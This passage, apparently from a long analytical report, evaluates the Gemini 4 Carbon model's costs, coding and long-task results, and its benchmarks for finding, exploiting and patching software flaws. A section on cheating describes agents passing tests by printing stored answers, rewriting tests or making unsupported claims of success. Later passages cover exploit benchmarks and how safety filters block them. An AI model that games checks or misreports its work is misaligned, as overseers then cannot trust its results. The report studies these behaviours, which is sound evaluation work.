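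In the same comparison, Opus 5.5 costs $21.07 a task when customers buy it through Google, instead of $10.04. Even between two Google services, Argon's cost differed, at $9.95 on AI Studio and $7.68 on Vertex. The most likely explanation is that the services reuse cached text at different rates, which Artificial Analysis measures and includes in its costs. Carbon's 23% saving over Opus 5.5 therefore depends on where the customer buys each model.

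Carbon also took longer per task, averaging 32.8 minutes compared with 24.9 for Opus 5.5 on Google's platform, even though Carbon had written fewer tokens per task at launch. But in the latency test, Carbon began its final answer after 69 seconds and Opus 5.5 after 328, so Carbon may feel faster in conversation.

Reliability was a bigger problem for Carbon in those measurements. At high effort, 14.4% of requests to Carbon failed, against 3.8% for Opus 5.5. Carbon's failure rate was 4.6% at medium effort and 2.5% at low. These failures may reflect overloaded servers soon after the public launch more than the model itself, but customers have to resend failed requests either way.

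### Other rankings

Carbon and Opus 5.5 are also almost level on the Vals Index, a composite from the testing company Vals AI. In Google DeepMind's table, Carbon scores 70.4% and Opus 5.5 scores 70.2%. Both composites rank Carbon higher, but a 0.2-point lead on the Vals Index is almost no further evidence that Carbon is better.

The two composites rank the next models, Argon and GPT-6 Astra, in opposite order. Argon scores 69.2% on the Vals Index, 1.2 points behind Carbon and 4.2 ahead of Astra, which scores 65.0%. On the Intelligence Index, Argon is 9 points behind Carbon and 7 behind Astra. If the choice of tests can change a comparison by that much, a one-point lead at the top can't show which model is better in general.

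Carbon does much better against Opus 5.5 in Google's table than on either composite. The table has scores for both models on 14 individual benchmarks, and Carbon wins 12. Some margins are large. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can follow chains of links through very long documents, Carbon scores 96.2% and Opus 5.5 scores 66.8%. Opus 5.5 wins on FrontierSWE 2, a coding test, by 62.3% to 61.2%, and on OSWorld-2.1, a test of operating a computer through its screen, by 87.2% to 81.5%.

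Google chose which benchmarks to include, though. Its table has none of the four components of the Intelligence Index on which Carbon fell behind Opus 5.5 overall, but it also leaves out HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, where Carbon came first. The 12 wins are good evidence that Carbon is stronger than Opus 5.5 in several areas, especially very long documents, but poor evidence of how the two compare on an average task, because the 14 tests weren't chosen to represent one.

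Human voters ranked Carbon lower, at least for building websites. HelenTech reported that it placed fourth on WebDev Arena. That ranking reflects voters' taste as well as how well the sites work, and it covers only web development.

Buyers may care most about rankings for their own profession. In early November, Artificial Analysis ranked models in six fields, including finance, law, medicine and engineering. Opus 5.5 came first in all six, with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 second. Carbon was not yet in that table, so a law firm or hospital could not use it to compare Carbon with Opus 5.5.

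## How well does Carbon do at coding and long tasks?

Carbon is among the best models at coding and leads its rivals on several tests of long tasks. Google says its engineers have seen the model work for days, but nobody outside the company has tested this. In the independent tests with published times, typical runs lasted from about twenty minutes to an hour, and Carbon was often slow because it did much more than the task required.

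*Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) quotes a claim from Google's launch post: "Internally, our teams have seen Carbon run for days." The post also says the model carried on after some approaches failed. Varun Mohan, who heads Antigravity at Google, wrote on X that people there had enjoyed using Carbon on "their hardest tasks".

Long jobs are hard for agents because mistakes accumulate. An agent that makes an unrecoverable mistake on one step in 1,000 would finish a 400-step job about 67% of the time, but a 4,000-step job only about 2% of the time. A good score on half-hour tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do on three-day ones. Some unrecoverable mistakes leave the agent stuck, for example repeatedly trying the same broken fix. Others are shortcuts that make an unfinished job look finished, which can be worse because nobody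 may notice until later.

### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index scores a model together with a coding tool that programmers would use. On launch day, Carbon at high effort in Antigravity CLI scored 59, and Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort in Claude Code scored 62. Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon second among models, behind Opus 5.5. It also reported that day that GitHub's new Copilot Fusion, which divides work between Anthropic and OpenAI models, scored 2 points below Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and cost half as much per task. If that comparison used the same score of 62, Fusion was a point ahead of Carbon.

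Artificial Analysis gave two of Carbon's component scores, and Carbon came second on both, with 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 51% on FrontierCode 1.1. Artificial Analysis gave only one score for Opus 5.5, 56%. That score must be for FrontierCode, because 56% on Terminal-Bench would have put Opus 5.5 behind Carbon.

These runs are separate from those in the Intelligence Index, which uses the newer FrontierCode 2.0, so the FrontierCode scores aren't comparable. Both indexes use Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the Intelligence Index runs every model in the same plain harness. Carbon scored 65.2% in that harness and 64% in Google's own tool, so the tool made no visible difference on this test. If both runs covered the same 66 tasks three times each, the gap is about two successes in 198 attempts.

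The tool may matter more for Opus 5.5. In the plain harness it scored 59.6% on Terminal-Bench, well behind Carbon. Artificial Analysis' summary seems to place Opus ahead of Carbon when each model runs in its own company's tool, which would mean Claude Code added more than 4 points. So a programmer choosing between the two products should give more weight to the Coding Agent Index.

The 3-point gap is small. Amplifying's *gemini cli* describes what seems to be an earlier version of the index, with 358 tasks in three suites and three runs of each. With that many tasks and a moderate correlation between the two agents' failures, 3 points is only slightly more than one standard error.

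It is also much smaller than Google's earlier gap. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Gemini CLI*, which uses version 1.4 of the index, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 33 in Google's older tool and Claude Opus 5 a score of 68 in Claude Code. The two versions of the index have different scales, but the drop from 35 points to 3 is too large for that to explain. Most of the improvement probably came from the model, since Artificial Analysis' *Antigravity SDK vs. Opencode*, which uses version 2.0, still gives the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash only 33 in a newer Google harness.

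### Coding, computer use and long documents

Google's table covers a wider range of work. These are the results that bear on coding, long tasks and mathematics, from Google DeepMind:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE 2 | Software engineering | 61.2% | 55.0% | 65.5% | 62.3% |
| SWE-sweep | Software engineering | 9.6% | – | 9.5% | 3.6% |
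| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Professional work on a computer | 77.4% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 71.6% |
| OSWorld-2.1, offline subset | Operating a computer through its screen | 81.5% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office tasks across business apps | 53.9% | 51.3% | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Running a simulated business | $16,484 | $13,718 | $15,515 | $9,235 |
| GraphWalks | Following links through very long texts | 96.2% | 84.2% | 71.8% | 66.8% |
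| RiemannBench | Mathematics | 72.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

According to Aleinikov's *Gemini 4 Carbon Review* (2026), Google ran its own models but took most of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards and the companies' own reports. Small differences may therefore come from different harnesses or settings. Franzen counted Carbon first in 15 of the table's 17 rows, but it is first in 14 on Google DeepMind's page, because on RiemannBench it ties with Astra and loses to Argon.

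A model's score on SWE-sweep can depend heavily on the harness. In a later table, Google DeepMind gives each model two scores, one in its own company's harness and one in a plain harness called Mini-SWE. Gemini 4 Neon, the Google model that followed Carbon, scored 39.0% in Google's harness and 12.8% in Mini-SWE. Opus 5.5 scored 10.1% in its own company's harness and 3.6% in Mini-SWE. Carbon's table also gives Opus 5.5 a score of 3.6%, so it probably used Mini-SWE for every model. Carbon's near-tie with Astra, 9.6% to 9.5%, may therefore be a poor guide to how the two compare in the tools that programmers use.

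On FrontierSWE 2, Carbon improved on Argon by 6.2 percentage points but still finished third. It lost more clearly on OSWorld-2.1, where a model has to operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Opus 5.5 beat Carbon by 5.7 points on that test. Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of Anthropic's lower-ranked models, also beat Carbon, with a score of 83.9% in Google DeepMind's later table.

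Carbon does better on professional assignments. Agents' Last Exam combines computer use and knowledge work, so Google DeepMind lists it under the first in one table and the second in another. Carbon beats Astra on it by 4.3 points and also beats the newer Neon, which scored 75.8%. On AutomationBench, Carbon leads both Astra and Opus 5.5 by more than 11 points, one of its largest leads on any test of office work. The Intelligence Index uses Artificial Analysis's version of this Zapier test.

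Vending-Bench 2 comes closest to a long-running project, because a bad decision about stock or prices can leave less money for later ones. Carbon ended with 6% more money than Astra and 78% more than Opus 5.5. But the business runs on simulated time, so a long period of trading doesn't necessarily take the model long to complete.

Carbon's best result is on GraphWalks. Each question includes a long list of connections between items, and the model has to perform a breadth-first search: begin at one item, find everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on. The texts are between 256,000 and 1 million tokens long. The score is F1, which penalises both missing items and wrong ones:

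F1 = 2 × correct items listed / (items listed + items in the true answer)

If the true answer has ten items and a model lists nine, eight of them correct, the model scores 2 × 8 / (9 + 10), or 84.2%, which is Argon's average. Carbon's 96.2% means that it rarely missed an item or listed a wrong one. Aleinikov says Google calculated this score for every model in the table, which makes the comparison more consistent, although Google is not a neutral evaluator.

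This ability should help an agent trace which parts of a large program depend on which others. But a multi-day agent depends on a summary of its earlier work once its context window is full, and GraphWalks doesn't test how well a model writes or uses one.

### Office work and mathematics

Carbon scored 1609 on AA-Briefcase, the test of long office assignments, 126 Elo points above Argon. By the Elo formula used in chess, Carbon would win about two in three comparisons with Argon. Grok 4.7 (1638), Muse Wonder (1659), Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all scored higher than Carbon, which would win about 40% of comparisons with Kimi.

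Artificial Analysis rated the analytical quality of Carbon's work (1671, 120 points above Argon) higher than its presentation (1598). A manager who wants a slide deck ready to send to a client might therefore prefer one of Carbon's rivals, though presentation matters less to someone who plans to rewrite the text anyway.

Carbon scored lower than Argon only on RiemannBench, where it got 72% to Argon's 76%. Every RiemannBench score that Google DeepMind lists is a multiple of 0.8%, which would fit 25 problems with five attempts at each. If so, the drop is equivalent to one problem, and the standard error of a single score is about 9 percentage points, so the drop isn't evidence that Carbon is worse at mathematics. The result doesn't show improvement either, though Neon's 84% suggests there was room for it.

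### Cheating and unsupported claims

An automatic test checks the result of an agent's work, so an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work. Suppose the task is to repair a program that sorts records, and the test compares the program's output with a stored file. An agent could cheat by printing the contents of that file, changing the test so that it always passes, or downloading somebody else's solution. Each of these would get full marks unless someone examined what the agent did.

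To count cheating, a person or another model must therefore review the record of each successful run. The obvious correction is to treat successes achieved by cheating as failures. If an agent passes 130 of 198 attempts and reviewers find that it cheated in six of those passes, its score falls from 65.7% to 62.6%. Google DeepMind's later tables give "cheating-adjusted" accuracy for Terminal-Bench 4.1, presumably calculated in a similar way, but they include no figure for Carbon.

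Google reported that successful cheating attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0 fell to zero with Carbon and that unsupported claims fell to half of Argon's level, according to O'Shei (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*. Google does not appear to have published how it looked for cheating, how many runs it examined or what it counted as an attempt.

The count includes only successful attempts to cheat, so it leaves out an agent that tries to open the answer file and finds it locked. A count of zero could mean that Carbon stopped trying to cheat, that Google secured the test environment better, or that the reviewers missed something. Only the first would make the model more trustworthy on a company's own servers, where nobody has blocked the shortcuts.

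Even if Google examined 198 independent runs and found no cheating, the agent could still cheat on longer jobs. The true rate could be as high as about 1.5% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, on a job that takes several days and consists of 100 pieces, each about the size of one run, the agent would cheat at least once 78% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, it would do so about 10% of the time. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, Google would need about 3,000 runs with no cheating.

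An agent may also make unsupported claims, such as reporting that all tests pass when it never ran them, or naming a cause for a bug without checking it. On a long job, it may then build hours of work on a false claim. Halving such claims would be valuable, but Google gave no starting rate. It is therefore unclear whether the agent would still need constant checking, as it would if the rate fell from 20% of reports to 10%.

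On AA-Omniscience, the nearest outside measurement, Carbon answered more questions wrongly than Argon (4.6% of all questions, compared with about 2.1%). This doesn't contradict Google, because recalling facts without tools is different from reporting honestly on work in progress. But it is a reason not to treat Carbon as more careful than Argon in general.

### What developers found after the public release

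Google opened Carbon to the public on 10 November, and developers began testing it on their own code within hours. *Two Hours of Carbon* (paddo, 2026) tested models on six changes that programmers had already made to a commercial codebase. For each change, paddo restored the code to its earlier state, asked the model to make the change, and graded the result with the tests that came with the original fix. Each model had 20 runs, and Carbon ran at medium effort.

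| 20 runs each | Carbon | Argon | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed every test | 17 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Output tokens | 1.82 million | 1.37 million | 450,000 | 494,000 |
| Total cost | $60.38 | $57.68 | $60.14 | $38.45 |
| Cost per successful run | $3.55 | $3.61 | $4.63 | $2.96 |

The last row is the total cost divided by the number of successful runs. None of the models broke a test that had passed before. Carbon's lead over Argon came from one run of one change, and paddo calls that a tie. Its lead over the two Claude models is larger but could also be luck. Even if the runs were independent, two equally good models would show a gap of four or more in Carbon's favour about one time in seven. The runs weren't independent, because they repeated the same six changes.

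Carbon was the most successful model in this test and one of the more expensive. Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, warned buyers that a low price per token can mislead, because a job's cost depends on how many tokens, retries and human corrections it needs. The figures in the table use Google's half-price offer, which ran until 30 November. At the standard price, Carbon's 20 runs would cost about $121, or roughly $7.10 per success, 2.4 times as much as Opus 5.5.

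Carbon may be similar to Argon because it was built from it. According to paddo, the model card describes Carbon as "based on Gemini 4 Argon", and Google wrote in its public launch post that Carbon works by "using more tokens than Argon" to explore, reason and check its work. Some of Carbon's advantage on benchmarks may therefore come from working longer on each problem.

That extra work takes time. The average fix in paddo's test took 30 minutes, and the longest took 46. Kernel's *Why is Gemini 4 Carbon taking so long?* (2026) describes harder tasks, in which an agent gets a codebase with a bug and a report of only its symptoms. Carbon spent close to an hour on tasks that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra usually finished in a few minutes.

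Kernel, a company that had been testing Carbon on its own private tasks, went through the runs step by step to find out why. Slow servers and slow text generation explained only 16–30% of the extra time compared with Astra, and just under half compared with Opus 5.5. The rest came from Carbon doing more work. It took about seven steps for every one of Astra's, and eleven times as many actions, such as opening files and running commands. Because the harness resends the growing history at every step, Carbon processed more than sixteen times as much input as Astra.

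Carbon used about half of its steps for work nobody had requested. After finding the cause of a bug, it kept inspecting other parts of the program and added protections against problems the bug report had already ruled out. It also reread code. Of the lines it read, 39% were ones it had already seen, compared with 7% for Astra.

In one run, Carbon identified the cause after about six minutes but didn't write any code for another 25. Kernel repeated the task with a modified harness that asked the model every five turns whether it already had enough information to make the fix. The delay fell to about 10 minutes, and the whole run took 28 minutes instead of 37. Kernel concluded that the slowness came from Carbon's behavior rather than a lack of knowledge. That is plausible, though a single pair of runs can't rule out ordinary variation.

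Kernel also tested whether the harness was causing the slowness, but Carbon was no faster in two other coding tools. It did worse at low effort, often producing no fix and repeatedly rereading the same code. This is direct evidence of Carbon getting stuck on tasks far shorter than a day.

Carbon's thoroughness might be useful in a security review or a large migration, where a hidden problem can do serious harm and nobody is waiting for the result. For a small bug, it is mostly a nuisance. It could also produce changes that maintainers don't want, which may partly explain why Carbon trails Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades code on whether a maintainer would accept it.

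Other users also complained that Carbon was slow. Kernel quotes a developer, Theo, who timed Carbon at low effort at 22 minutes 21 seconds, against 9 minutes 33 seconds for Opus 5.5 at high effort. Another, Simon Mahns, called Carbon "nearly unusable because of how slow it is" but thought that people were underrating it. People with complaints are more likely to post, so the timed comparisons are more informative than the number of complaints.

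### Runs that last for days

None of the independent evidence covers work lasting days. The longest run in paddo's test was 46 minutes, Kernel's took about an hour, and Artificial Analysis measured an average of about half an hour per task on its Intelligence Index. Google DeepMind's page quotes an early customer who said Gemini 4 completed its long-running tasks every time, but didn't name Carbon or say how long the tasks took. The only other evidence is Google's statement about its own engineers, which doesn't include a log, a success rate or a description of how much help the model got.

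A long run can also be unproductive. A model that takes an hour to fix a bug that others fix in minutes will also take longer on a large project. Judging the claim would require knowing what Carbon accomplished in those days and how long another model or a human engineer would have taken to do the same.

Subscribers would struggle to try it themselves. paddo ran four sessions at once on Google's $99.99-a-month plan and reached the usage limit after two hours, with thirteen fixes finished and four interrupted. The limit reset about two hours later. The allowance had covered 8.3 hours of agent time, so a single agent working continuously might have lasted until the reset, although paddo didn't test this. On the day of Carbon's public release, Google also introduced a preview feature in Antigravity that has a team of agents divide up a project and check one another's work. It might suit long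 projects, but it uses up the allowance several times faster.

Developers who pay by the token have no such limit, but their costs grow with use. The 8.3 hours of work in paddo's test used about $50 of tokens at the launch price. At the standard price, the same work would cost about $12 an hour, so one agent working for three days would cost around $870. Repeating such a job 20 times, as paddo did with the short ones, would cost more than $17,000 for Carbon alone, not counting the cost of having an engineer check the results.

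## How good is Carbon at finding, exploiting and fixing security flaws?

Carbon is well ahead of the rivals in Google's table at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Its leads at finding and fixing flaws are small enough to be due to chance. It took all three tests without guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, so most customers will probably get weaker results, especially at exploiting flaws.

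### Finding, proving and patching

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. Security teams first have to find it. They may then build an exploit, a working way to use the flaw, to prove that it is dangerous. Then they write a patch, a code change that removes the flaw.

Exploits help defenders decide which flaws to fix first. Suppose a scanning tool reports 200 possible flaws in a hospital's records system, and the hospital's programmers can patch ten a week. If they work through the list in random order, a dangerous flaw will wait about ten weeks on average. If working exploits show that six of the flaws are dangerous, the programmers can fix those in the first week. After patching, they can rerun each exploit to check that the fix works. A failed attempt to exploit a flaw proves much less than a successful one, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.

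*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) calls exploitation dual-use because an exploit that helps a defender set priorities would also save an attacker work.

Google reported one benchmark for each kind of work. The scores come from Google DeepMind's table:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Finding | 344 | 88.2% | 83.4% | 85.4% | – |
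| ExploitGym | Exploiting | 898 | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% |
| CWE-bench | Fixing | 100 | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |

The percentages can only be compared within a row. As SmartArena's *Gemini 4 Carbon má posilniť kyberobranu. Čo skutočne dokazujú jeho rekordné výsledky?* (2026) points out, the three tests have different tasks and rules, so Carbon's higher score for fixing than for exploiting doesn't show that it is better at defence than at attack.

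### Finding flaws

SEC-bench Pro measures whether an agent can rediscover a real flaw in a very large program. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) built it at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign from flaws that had already been reported and fixed. Of the 344 flaws, 103 are in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs scripts on web pages; 104 are in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's equivalent; and 137 are in the Linux kernel. Google had paid $1.54 million in rewards for 86 of the V8 reports.

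The agent gets the source code, the part of it to search, the type of flaw and the type of error to expect. It has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw. The instructions forbid fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs until one crashes it), so the agent has to reason about the code.

The researchers grade an answer by running it on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the software. An AI judge then decides whether the crash came from the right flaw. Of the successes it credited, 99.1% were real, and it credited 97.2% of all real successes. A common, simpler rule, which requires the vulnerable version to crash and the patched version to run cleanly, would have rejected 204 of 464 real successes.

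The best agent in the original paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's own coding tool, found 58.4% of the flaws. Carbon's 88.2% is much higher, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra is only 2.8 percentage points, or about ten tasks. That is about one and a half standard errors if the two models' errors are moderately correlated. Carbon's improvement over Argon is more likely to be real, at about two and a half standard errors.

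It is also unclear exactly what Google ran. A score of 88.2% on 344 tasks would mean completing 303.4 tasks, which is impossible in a single run, so Google must have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks.

Memory may also have helped every model, since the flaws come from public reports, some of them years old.

### Exploiting flaws

ExploitGym tests the step that follows SEC-bench Pro. The agent is given a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn them into a working exploit. Wang and Schiller's group at Berkeley and three other academic institutions designed the benchmark. Staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic commented on the design, provided access to models and helped with some of the experiments. Anthropic had an interest in a harder test because no public exploit benchmark had been difficult enough to measure its Claude Mythos Preview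 model.

The 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. To succeed, an agent must run code with privileges it should not have and submit a newly generated secret from the target that only such code could read. An AI judge then checks the record of the run to confirm that the agent used the assigned flaw.

Agents often got the secret through a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 captured 210 secrets, but it got 90 of them this way, so its official score was 120. Finding another way in is an impressive skill, but it doesn't help a defender who wants to know whether one particular flaw is dangerous.

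Carbon's 54.8% corresponds to about 492 tasks, compared with 381 for Astra. Carbon's lead is 12.4 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference would be 2.3 points even if the two models' errors were unrelated. The gap is too large to be luck, but a difference in how the models were tested might explain it.

Carbon alone exploited about twice as many flaws as all the models in the May paper combined. Those models exploited 239, including some runs with extra time. Mythos Preview had the highest score, with 157, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited 12. The maximum possible score is unknown, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

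Part of the increase could come from easier conditions. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt and two hours, and Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when they extended the limit to six hours. Google does not appear to have published Carbon's time limit or said whether the 54.8% includes secrets that the model captured through the wrong flaw. Counting those would have raised GPT-5.5's score from 13.4% to 23.4%, a difference almost as large as Carbon's lead over Astra. If Google counted them for Carbon but not for Astra, that could explain most of the lead, though there is no sign that it did so.

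Google also holds private records about many of the flaws in ExploitGym. Of the 898 tasks, 705 involve either V8, which Google makes, or ordinary programs taken from OSS-Fuzz, a free service Google runs to find flaws in open-source software. Nothing suggests that Google trained Carbon on these records, and few complete exploits for the flaws are public, so memorised answers should help less on ExploitGym than on SEC-bench Pro.

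### Fixing flaws

Collinear AI, which makes tests and training material for AI developers, launched CWE-bench in September. The name refers to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the ways software can be insecure. The benchmark's 100 tasks cover 54 types of weakness, and each task requires an agent to repair an open-source program.

Collinear AI (2026) designed the tasks so that agents could not pass just by knowing the published fix. One task involved a flaw in how a program cancels access tokens, which work like temporary passwords. Three of four leading agents repaired the publicly documented cases but missed one that was new in the task. They got no credit, which is harsh but sensible because an attacker could still exploit the case they missed.

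A good test also has to catch patches that remove a flaw by breaking the program. Vals AI's own patching test rebuilds the program, checks that the original trigger no longer works, and compares the program's behaviour with that of the maintainers' fixed version on hidden inputs. An agent that deleted the vulnerable feature would probably fail the comparison.

On CWE-bench, Carbon fixed three more programs than Argon and Astra, and four more than Opus 5.5. With 100 tasks, each score's standard error is about 4.5 points, so this is a tie. The improvement since the benchmark launched is more informative. The best model then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 47%, and every model failed the same 18 tasks. If the tasks have not changed, Carbon fixed 24 more of them than Fable 5 had eight weeks earlier. Some of that gain could come from practice on similar tasks, which Collinear sells as training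 environments.

This is also the only one of Carbon's three security scores that appeared on the benchmark maker's own leaderboard. The day after the launch, SmartArena found Carbon listed there at 71% and Argon at 68%. The public leaderboards for SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym did not list Carbon at that time.

### Who ran the rivals' tests?

Google DeepMind does not state in its table who tested the rival models on these benchmarks. Astra's 85.4% may be OpenAI's own figure, because Google took most of the table's rival scores from elsewhere and, according to Lee and colleagues, OpenAI has used SEC-bench Pro to evaluate its models.

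Such details would belong in a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. paddo quotes one for Carbon, but Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, still had no entry for Carbon in late November.

The time limit alone can change a ranking. In the SEC-bench Pro paper, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 22% of the V8 tasks, but it ran out of time on 67 of the 103. It solved 61% of those it finished. Carbon is also slow, so a score from a run with no time limit could overstate its ability relative to a rival that had 90 minutes.

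Opus 5.5 has no SEC-bench Pro score, possibly because of Anthropic's guardrails. Lee's team used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, outside the programme in which Anthropic approves security researchers. Guardrails blocked the newer Claude models there, so the team tested the older Opus 4.6.

Guardrails or caution might also have lowered Opus 5.5's score of 34.5% on ExploitGym. In May, Opus 4.7 produced 7 exploits, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, and it often stopped early after judging that a flaw was unexploitable. A model can therefore score low because it gave up, even if it was able to do the task.

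Google's table also leaves out Anthropic's Mythos models, which led ExploitGym in the spring, and any special security versions of OpenAI's models. Carbon's exploitation results support Kavukcuoglu's description of its cybersecurity as "state-of-the-art" relative to the models in the table, but we don't know whether any other model was better in late October.

### Results without guardrails

Google says it ran these evaluations without guardrails (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*). This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the results are a poor predictor of what customers will get.

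ExploitGym measured the difference for another model, GPT-5.5, which produced 120 working exploits with OpenAI's filters off and none with the default filters on and an ordinary prompt. In nearly nine out of ten cases, the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools. In the rest, the agent looked around the system but made no progress towards an exploit.

Carbon's filters may be looser or stricter, and Google does not appear to have published scores with them on. The filters probably affect fixing flaws the least, because a request to repair a program looks least like an attack. They could affect finding flaws much more. SEC-bench Pro requires an input that makes software crash, and a filter can't easily distinguish a maintainer's request for one from an attacker's. A developer with ordinary access might therefore get repairs close to the benchmark's level but no exploits.

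"Without guardrails" is also ambiguous. Google may have switched off Carbon's filters, or it may have tested a version with less training to refuse. Switching off filters does not remove a model's trained tendency to refuse. Without filters, GPT-5.4 still refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks, and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, refused 23. If Google tested a version with less training to refuse, even an approved defender might not have access to the exact model that scored 54.8%.

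### Evidence from inside Google

Google also compared Carbon and Argon at writing secure code, and Pogorelec reports that Carbon succeeded more than twice as often. This skill differs from repairing old code and is valuable because it prevents flaws. But Google again gave no starting rate, so the rise could be from 5% to 11% or from 40% to 85%. The Chrome team's comparison of Carbon's fixes with those of an unnamed rival is just as hard to interpret.

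Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, reported that Carbon led its benchmarks for web penetration testing, which means checking a website for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* describes a public set of 246 challenges, 31 of them in web security, though Wiz may have used a different set for Carbon. In the public set, an agent gets three runs at each challenge and Wiz counts the best, so an agent with an even chance of success on each run would score 87.5% rather than 50%.

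The strongest evidence from real software concerns Signal, the encrypted messaging app. On 10 November, the day of Carbon's public release, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) described agents that had mathematically proved properties of Signal's code. The agents were built on Carbon, according to *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026).

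A proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, whereas ordinary testing can miss flaws that appear only on inputs nobody tried. The agents, part of a system called AlphaProof Code, wrote more than three million lines of proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions that a processor runs, which also rules out errors introduced when a compiler translates correct source code.

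Because Lean checks every step, an agent can't get a false proof accepted by sounding convincing. People still have to check that it proves the statements that matter. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work covered only a small compiled program for one-to-one sessions and messages, and left out the rest of Signal's code library. It gives the proof's length as 6.5 million lines, perhaps counting something that Kohli and Chaudhuri left out.

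This is impressive defensive work, and none of the three benchmarks measures anything like it. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Carbon, because AlphaProof Code is a specialised system built around the model. A developer who asks Carbon alone to verify a payment app cannot count on the same result.

### From benchmarks to defended systems

Modern operating systems and browsers have built-in protections that make flaws harder to exploit. In ExploitGym's main experiment, the researchers switched off several of these. They then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on:

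| Model | Exploits, protections off | Exploits, protections on | Share that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Google does not appear to have stated which setting it used for Carbon. If the protections were off, and Carbon kept 18% to 29% of its successes with them on, its 492 exploits would fall to about 86 to 141, or 10% to 16% of the tasks. Carbon might do better than that, because the better models in May kept a larger share of their successes.

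Attacking a real organisation has other difficulties. ExploitGym's agents had the source code and could reset the target whenever an attempt failed. At a real company, staff may notice the first failed attempt. The benchmark also has no tasks for Windows, iOS or Android.

Some of the test's restrictions, however, could make the scores too low as a guide to what skilled people can do with the model. The researchers allowed one attempt per task and supplied no specialised security tools. A well-funded team could run an agent many times, give it better tools and have an expert finish the exploits it left half done.

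SEC-bench Pro is easier than real bug hunting in an important way, because the agent is told that a flaw exists, what type it is and roughly where to look. Someone auditing a browser has no such hints and spends most of the time on code with nothing wrong in it. But some of the ability clearly carries over. While building and running the benchmark, Lee's team found two previously unknown flaws in V8, and one in SpiderMonkey that somebody else had already reported. Google paid a $20,000 reward for one of the V8 flaws. The models the team tested were much weaker than Carbon.

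Even if benchmark results carried over perfectly to real software, people would still have work to do. An agent that found 88% of a program's flaws and correctly fixed 71% of those would remove about 62% of them overall. Maintainers would still have to review the patches, and users would have to install them.

### Later models

Carbon soon lost its lead at finding flaws. In Google DeepMind's later table, Gemini 4 Neon scores 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 88.3%, level with Carbon. Only about a tenth of the tasks are left to solve, so the benchmark is becoming less able to distinguish between the best models.

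Neon scored 70.7% on CWE-Bench v2, a newer version of the repair test, so its score is not directly comparable with Carbon's 71.0%. Opus 5.5 scored almost the same on both versions, 67.0% and 67.1%, which suggests that the two versions are about equally hard and that Neon is no better than Carbon at fixing flaws.

Google dropped ExploitGym, the one security test where Carbon had a clear lead, from the later table. It used WebExploitBench instead, on which Neon scored 51.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 37.1%.

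## How was Carbon tested for danger, and what safeguards does it have?

Carbon uses safeguards that Google built for Argon, and the few safety results Google announced for Carbon are better than Argon's. Those results do not settle whether Carbon could help someone cause severe harm, which is the main question in Google's safety policy. Google examined that question for Argon in a report of more than 90 pages, but it does not appear to have announced an answer for Carbon.

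### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's policy for testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, is the fourth since May 2024, according to Google DeepMind.

The policy is built around critical capability levels. A model reaches one of these levels when it could raise the risk of severe harm if nobody added safeguards. To set a level, Google works out the main ways a model could lead to such harm and then the minimum abilities it would need. There are five levels:

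| Risk | What a model at the critical level can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
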